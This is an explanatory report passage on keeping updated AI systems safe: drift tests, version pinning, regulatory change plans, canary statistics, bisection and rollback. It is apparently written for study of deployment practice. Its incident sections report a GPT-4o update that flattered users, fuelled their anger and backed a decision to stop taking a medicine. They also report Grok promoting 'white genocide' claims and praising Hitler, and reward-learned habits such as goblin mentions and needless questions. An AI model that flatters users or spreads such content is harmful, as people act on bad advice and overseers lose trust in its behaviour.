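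Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all the numbers in the prime test were prime. When they added composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version was working out the answer, so the collapse reflected a change in the model's usual answer. The programming result had a similar explanation. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the test counted those answers as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct. Chen and colleagues later repeated the prime test with equal numbers of primes and composites, and accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version.

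The dispute was about whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but a change in its behaviour can also harm customers. A company's software that ran the model's code directly would have stopped working in June, however good the code was. Likewise, the employee who reviews refunds needs to know whether the agent's behaviour changed in the cases she relies on.

Sending the same test requests at intervals, as Akhtyamov recommends, can reveal such changes, but it can take a lot of requests. Suppose the shop's agent gives a different refund decision in 2% of cases when it is run twice on the same request with no update, and a silent update raises that to 5%. With 100 test requests, the shop should expect about two changed decisions without an update and five with one. If it investigates whenever there are six or more, it will rarely raise a false alarm, but it will miss the update about six times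 in ten. With 1,000 requests, it should expect about 20 changed decisions without an update and 50 with one, which are hard to confuse.

A test can reveal more by sending each request several times and comparing the spread of answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used this approach in the summer of 2024 to check commercial services that ran four of Meta's Llama models. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers with a different statistical pattern from those produced by Meta's published weights. One possible cause is that a provider compressed the model to save money. A closed model has no published weights to test against, so the shop would have to compare new answers with ones it saved earlier.

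### What pinning and notices can do

Providers can make changes less surprising by letting customers *pin* a version, which means requesting a named release that the provider promises not to change. Researchers could compare GPT-4's March and June versions because OpenAI still offered each under its own dated name. Pinning also lets a customer test a new version on stored conversations before switching.

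While the shop stays on a pinned version, it goes without the provider's improvements. Providers eventually retire old models, and the shop then has to accept all the changes it has put off in one step, with more flips for its staff to learn at once. Pinning therefore replaces many small, unannounced changes with a few large ones whose dates are known. Staff can prepare for these if the retirement notice leaves enough time for the tests.

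Providers also publish release notes, and Anthropic has published the standing instructions behind its own chat apps since 2024. Those instructions help the apps' users understand a change in tone or behaviour. They are of little use for understanding a shop's agent, which runs on the shop's instructions. A general release note can't list the shop's negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Only the shop can find those, by running both versions on its own cases.

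The evidence on whether notices help users is thin. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and other research in which just announcing an update helped to restore trust after failures. A notice that restores trust is useful if the update fixed the problem but harmful if it didn't, and users can't tell which from a bare announcement.

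Mohanty and colleagues also observed people who did know about a new model. For two weeks, ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photos could switch between the old and new face-recognition models. The site identified each model but didn't explain how the two differed. The users preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. They also invented explanations that contradicted each other. One thought the old model was slower, though both took the same time, and another suspected that the new one could read writing in the pictures. Knowing about the change helped them compare the models but didn't give them an accurate idea of how either one worked.

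Frequent updates make notices harder to use. Cursor's five-hour cycle would allow up to 33 releases a week, too many for users to study a notice for each and still get their work done. Mohanty and colleagues review research on ordinary software, which found that many people turn off automatic updates after a bad experience and that unclear messages make them more reluctant to install new versions. Neither their own experiments nor those of Bansal and colleagues measured how many notices people will read.

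A sensible policy for the shop would be to tell staff only about changes that affect what they should do. If an update causes no new failures on the stored conversations, a log entry is enough. If it makes the agent fail on returned gifts, the employee who reviews refunds needs a message saying so before the update goes live.

### Approving changes in advance

A regulator who approves one fixed version of a system can require a new review after every change. That protects against bad updates but also delays good ones, and it makes a system that learns every day impossible to sell. US and EU rules let a company avoid these reviews by describing future changes when it first seeks approval.

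For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a description of planned changes a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without another submission, as long as it follows the plan's procedure.

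The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan list the intended modifications, include a protocol for carrying them out, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass, and how the company will release the update and inform users. For example, a company that sells software for spotting skin cancer might plan to retrain it on pictures from new cameras, provided it still detects a stated share of cancers in a fixed set of test images. The company couldn't use that plan to start diagnosing a different disease. A plan that compared each version only with the one before would allow bio-creep.

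The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it puts such a system on the market. Three provisions then govern later changes:

- Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification". It is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.
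- Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.
- Article 15(4) requires providers of such systems to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This is the cycle that ruined the simulated shopping models.

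Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions for use to describe any changes the provider has determined in advance. An employer whose loan officers use such a system should therefore know what kinds of change to expect, though the article doesn't require the provider to notify the employer each time one happens.

These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. Akhtyamov reports that, under the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments to the Act, they begin on 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028.

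### Does the plan have to be about text?

Akhtyamov argues that a lender can satisfy Article 43(4) by letting software change only the harness. If the permitted edits, the library of replacement parts and the gate's acceptance rule are fixed, the provider can list every version the system could reach. In the credit-screening simulation, the software could change only a threshold, the kinds of match that count, or the method for calculating ownership, so such a list is feasible.

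But neither set of rules requires planned changes to be confined to text. The FDA's guidance explicitly covers retraining, and Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system "and its performance", wherever they are stored. The provider has to say beforehand what will change and within what limits. For example, a company could plan to retrain the weights each month on a stated kind of data and release the result only if it passes stated tests.

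An agent that writes its own instructions may be harder for a plan to cover, even though people can read every word. Nobody can list all the sentences a language model might add to a returns policy, so the plan would have to limit the procedure and the results, for example by fixing the tests and requiring a person to approve each edit. Akhtyamov concedes that free-text edits could cause regressions in more places than the changes on the simulation's short list could, and that no regulator has reviewed the design.

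The rules for US banks are less settled. According to Akhtyamov, the banking agencies replaced their main guidance on managing model risk on 17 April 2026, and the new document excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies also announced that they would ask for information about banks' use of AI. Fair lending laws still apply whatever software a bank uses, but banks have no official template for deciding when a changed agent needs a new review.

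| Rules | What a company can change without fresh approval | What requires it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, devices with an authorised plan | Changes in the plan, made by the plan's procedure | Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes determined in advance and documented, and unplanned ones that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Substantial modifications |
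| US bank guidance of April 2026 | Not specified for generative or agentic AI | Not specified for generative or agentic AI |

### Changes outside the model

Rules for the most capable AI models tend to focus on testing the model before its release. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that these tests miss a growing share of what makes a system capable. A customer can give a released model better tools, let it spend more computation on each answer, or connect it to data that the developer never had. In one of their examples, a method of combining many attempts let a model with 4 billion weights match larger reasoning models.

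Most updates to a harness, memory or tool library are changes of this sort. Goemans and colleagues add that if models start to learn continually, one that was safe at release could drift into unsafe behaviour because users deliberately feed it bad data or because it gradually loses its safety training. They recommend more monitoring after release, and rules for both the systems that companies build on a model and the companies themselves. They still want models to be tested, and they accept that some of the alternatives may prove impractical.

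The EU's rules for high-risk uses handle this better because they apply to the whole AI system. If a lender adds a tool that changes who gets a loan, it has to consider whether adding the tool is a substantial modification, even if the model's weights stay the same.

There is little evidence yet on how well approval in advance works. In the EU, the new duties for credit scoring can't produce any results before December 2027. In the United States, the FDA's authorisation of a plan shows that its reviewers found the procedure acceptable, but measuring the effect of approval would mean following the updates companies later made and counting how many helped or harmed patients. Simulations by Feng and colleagues for diagnostic software and by Akhtyamov for credit screening suggest that a fixed acceptance rule can keep out harmful updates. But the researchers knew the true effect of every update,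 unlike a regulator reading a company's change log.

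## How quickly are bad updates found and undone?

Some harmful updates will pass any test a company can afford, so the damage depends on how long they stay in use. Recovery has four stages: noticing that the system has got worse, finding the change responsible, reverting it, and repairing what the system did in the meantime. If the online shop's agent starts refusing refunds on broken kettles, the shop can restore an earlier version in minutes once it knows which one. But the shop may take weeks to notice the refusals, and it still has to find the customers who were refused and refund them.

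### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the clearest public account of a learned fault. It reports that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably increased the flattery further, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

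OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger A/B test would probably have only made the same result more certain, since it would still have measured whether people liked the model.

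The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night its engineers edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, three of them before OpenAI recognised the problem. OpenAI could restore the old model before it understood the cause because it knew which update to suspect.

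OpenAI hadn't announced that update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. In a later update, on 29 October 2026, it gave users of ChatGPT's free version a model with shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that this time OpenAI disclosed the same day that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. On a set of hard health questions, its score fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. OpenAI had measured this decline before it released the update.

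### Incidents compared

Most other well-documented incidents involved no training on users' reactions. Two concerned Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025 it began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the bot's instructions, made at 3:15 a.m. on 14 May by someone who bypassed the company's review process. The statement doesn't include the time of the reversal, but 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the behaviour lasted a few hours. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes.

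In July 2025, a code update accidentally restored old instructions, and Grok praised Hitler. xAI's engineers traced the behaviour to three lines by removing instructions one at a time. One of the three told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). According to a fuller copy of xAI's statement on the website *Groks instructies*, the company switched the bot off before it had fixed the fault, then deleted the instructions and replayed the posts that had provoked the worst replies.

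Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs its Claude models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes discarded the most likely next word. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding assistant to three product changes: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to write less.

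The two longest delays were at OpenAI. Its coding assistant Codex received a faulty change to its start-up code on 1 October 2025. An outside programmer, johnzfitch, found the cause and reported it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day. The other case was a learned habit of mentioning goblins, which began to attract attention in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for playful language.

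| Incident | Learned from a reward? | From release to noticing | From release to undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Yes | 3 days | 5 days |
| Goblins in OpenAI's models | Yes | Weeks | About 4 months to remove the source; the habit returned in the next model |
| Grok, May 2025 | No | Not published | A few hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | No | Overnight | 16 hours |
| Claude: wrong servers | No | About 3 weeks until an investigation | 30 days to the first fix, 42 to reach all of Anthropic's own service |
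| Claude: stray characters | No | Not published | 8 days |
| Claude: discarded words | No | Not published | About 10 days for one model, 18 for another |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | No, a deliberate choice | Soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | No | Not published | 15 days |
| Claude Code: shorter answers | No | Not published | 4 days |
| Codex start-up code | No | Not published | 100 days |

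In several cases, finding the problem took longer than undoing it. The Codex fault took 99 days to trace and one to fix. The reduced reasoning in Claude Code is an exception, because users complained early and the cause was known. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning setting after complaints about long waits. When users complained about the change, Anthropic first responded by trying to make the setting easier to find. Most users kept the new default, and Anthropic restored the old one after a month.

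Faults that stop a service are much easier to notice, because monitoring software can count failed logins but records a flattering answer as a successful request. OpenAI (2026) reported that a bad configuration update disrupted logins and other functions in July 2026, in two episodes of 51 and 34 minutes. OpenAI (2026) also reported an incident in June that lasted two and a quarter hours.

The table includes only two learned faults, which is too few to conclude that they take longer to undo than ordinary ones. The sample is also biased. Companies mostly publish accounts of faults that many users noticed, and the sample can't include faults that nobody has found yet.

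### What a canary can detect

A canary release limits how many people a bad update reaches while the company is still looking for problems. Suppose an update raises the share of cases the shop's agent gets wrong from 10% to 12%. The shop gives it to some customers and compares them with an equally large control group that still has the incumbent. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of cases needed in each group is about

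n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This gives about 3,840, and a standard correction for counting whole errors raises it to roughly 3,900. At 100,000 cases a day, the share of traffic in the canary determines how long that takes:

| Share in the canary | Time to detect | Further versions from a five-hour loop | Extra errors before detection | Extra errors per day of delay afterwards |
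|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 days | 18 | 78 | 20 |
| 10% | 9.4 hours | 1 | 78 | 200 |
| 50% | 1.9 hours | 0 | 78 | 1,000 |

A bad update causes about 78 extra errors before it is detected, whatever share of customers receives it, because 3,900 customers have to use the worse version first. A small canary reduces harm only if the shop is slow to respond. If staff take a day to act on the alarm, the total is 98 extra errors with a 1% canary and 1,078 with a 50% canary. A shop whose software reverts the update automatically can use a large canary and find out the same morning whether the update is bad.

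The shop could also compare the canary with all its other traffic instead of a group of equal size. A 1% canary would then need only about 2,100 cases, or two days, because the larger control group adds hardly any uncertainty. A test that can stop early, like PACE's, could finish even sooner if the harm were large.

Even two days is too long for a five-hour loop like Cursor's. A 1% canary handles about 208 cases between releases. To collect 3,900 cases before the next version is ready, the shop would have to put almost 19% of its traffic in the canary and the same share in the control group. Otherwise it would have to judge several versions together or slow the loop down.

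Rare faults are harder to detect. At first, Anthropic's routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. If a fault spoiled that share of the shop's cases, the error rate would rise from 10% to only about 10.7%. Detecting that rise would take roughly 28,000 cases in each group, or four weeks at 1%. Anthropic has far more traffic than the shop, but its canaries and tests missed the faults too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The harm was also uneven. After one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users got consistently poor answers even though the average fault rate was low.

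### Finding the update responsible

Suppose the shop discovers that today's agent is worse than the one from four days ago, with 19 updates in between. If it saved every version, it can test the one halfway between them to learn which half of the updates contains the harmful one. Repeating this finds the harmful update in at most five tests, and if that update changed only one thing, the shop has found the cause. If the shop had released all 19 changes together, it would have identified the bad release at once but would still have to work out which change was at fault.

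This works best when a single update causes a fault that then stays the same. Anthropic's routing fault began on 5 August 2025 but grew on 29 August, when a routine change in how its servers shared work sent many more requests to the wrong place. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests to that model. Someone looking only at the rise in complaints would have blamed the later change, and reverting it would have left the original fault in place. In the case of the discarded words, engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. This exposed a different fault that the workaround had been hiding.

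Overlapping updates also produce contradictory complaints. The three Claude Code changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments made the bug that deleted reasoning hard to reproduce inside Anthropic. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews, and finding its cause took over a week.

OpenAI's Codex team faced similar complaints in the autumn of 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team narrowed the search by removing more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off. Even ten switches allow 1,024 combinations. The team also gave employees the same setup as customers and linked each complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer. The team found several small problems, such as weaker performance on older machines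 and after repeated compaction, but no single large cause. It missed the start-up fault, which had been live for a month when the report came out.

Small written changes are the easiest to isolate. Anthropic's instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models with the instruction in place, and they reverted it immediately. The cause is harder to isolate in the GPT-4o update, because its individual changes seemed harmless separately. If two changes do damage only in combination, testing the versions in order will identify only the change added second, although both are equally responsible.

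### What software teams' experience suggests

DORA's surveys of software teams have often found that those who release frequently also recover from failures quickly. Frequent releases may help cause the faster recovery, because a team that releases every day has a well-practised process for sending out a fix and fewer changes to examine when something breaks.

More recent findings on AI-assisted work are less encouraging. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), which drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data, describes AI as an amplifier of what an organisation already does well or badly. AI use was associated with higher throughput but often with less stability (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gain in throughput was real but not huge. In a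 summary of the report, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, Sev (2026) lists small batches of changes, frequent saved versions and reliable rollback as protection against the instability.

Among the problems identified in DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI are that developers need more time to review what AI produces and that testing and approval become bottlenecks, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026). Spotify faced this pressure when AI helped it more than double the number of code changes it merged each month. It responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollback, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

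Records from automated software builds show similar signs of strain. CircleCI (2026), a company that runs such builds, analysed 28 million of them from September 2025 and found that average activity had risen 59% in a year. But according to Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the report, only 70.8% of builds on the main version of customers' code succeeded, the lowest share in five years, and recovering from a failure took 72 minutes on average. These builds run before release, so the recovery time measures how quickly programmers repair broken code, not how quickly a company notices harm to customers.

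The surveys can't show that releasing more often makes a team recover faster. Teams with good automated tests and experienced engineers may both release often and recover quickly, while a team without them might only cause more failures by releasing more often. Respondents also report their own performance, so their answers leave out failures they never noticed.

Bad updates are often harder to find and undo in a learning system than in ordinary software. A broken checkout page usually produces an error, and restoring the old code usually fixes it. An agent that grants too many refunds pleases customers instead of triggering an error, and its conversations may already be in the next training set, so the behaviour could return after a rollback. DORA's results therefore support small, reversible releases more strongly than they support fast learning from users.

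### Putting an earlier version back

How much a rollback undoes depends on where the update is stored.

| Place | What the company restores | What it may lose | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An earlier model | Everything else the model has learned since | The reward and training examples that caused the fault |
| Instructions | Earlier text, or a single line | Little, if the edits are separate | A conflict with a newer model |
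| Memory | An earlier copy, or the current one without the bad notes | Correct facts saved since that copy | Other notes that the agent based on the bad ones |

Restoring old weights is simple if the company has kept them, but it removes good changes along with bad ones. The restored model may also need its old instructions. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code's instructions for each model before release, so an older model might perform poorly with instructions written for its successor. The shop should therefore save the model, instructions and tools together as one version.

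An instruction can offset a fault in the weights for a while, as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit did. OpenAI later added an instruction to Codex to stop GPT-5.5 from talking about goblins, but the habit is still in the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to keep mentioning goblins.

Memory is harder to restore cleanly because good and bad entries are mixed together. Suppose the shop's agent saves a wrong refund rule on Monday, and customers give it 400 new addresses by Friday. Restoring Sunday's memory removes the rule and all the new addresses. Deleting only the rule keeps the addresses, but the agent may have written other notes based on the rule. To find them, the shop needs a record of which notes the agent had read when it wrote each new one. Ordinary software has a similar problem with databases. Playtech's *Inteligența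 artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme* warns that if an update has also changed a database, going back to the old program can cause further faults.

Rolling back an update doesn't reverse what the system has already done. Some losses are easy to compensate for. In April 2026, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers after some reported using up their allowance unusually fast. Other harm is harder to repair. Infobae reports that during the GPT-4o episode, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI's published remedies all applied to later releases and did nothing for people who had already acted on such advice. If the shop recorded the agent's version with every decision, it could repair more of the damage by reviewing the refunds that the faulty version had refused.

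### Bad data in the next training run

ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins because the mentions had entered OpenAI's training data. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which helped OpenAI find the source. Yet mentions also rose at nearly the same relative rate when the model wasn't using the Nerdy instructions. The habit probably spread through a cycle in which the model produced more creature metaphors, some of its answers became training examples, and training on them made the metaphors more common.

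OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in the model then in use. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than the previous model, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

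The same thing can happen after a rollback. Suppose the shop retrains its agent every night on the last 30 days of conversations, and a faulty version serves everyone for five days before the shop restores the old weights. About 17% of the next training set then comes from the faulty version, and some of those conversations stay in the training data for another month. Selecting conversations by rating makes this worse if the fault pleases customers. If 60% of the faulty version's conversations get five stars, compared with 40% of the others, and the shop trains only on five-star conversations, the faulty version's share rises to 23%.

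The shop can exclude these conversations if it has recorded which version produced each one. However, a model trained on the faulty version's answers may have passed the error on to data with a different version number. Searching for bad content is less reliable. OpenAI could search for words such as "goblin", though it found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A wrong refund contains no such word to search for.

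Cursor trains on conversations with the current version, which largely avoids stale examples. But each new version starts from the weights of the last, so a fault that entered 18 versions ago may still be there. Restoring a version from before the fault discards the useful training from all the versions since. And if the reward caused the fault, as it did with Composer's unnecessary questions, the developer has to correct the reward before training resumes, or the restored model will learn the same behaviour from new conversations.
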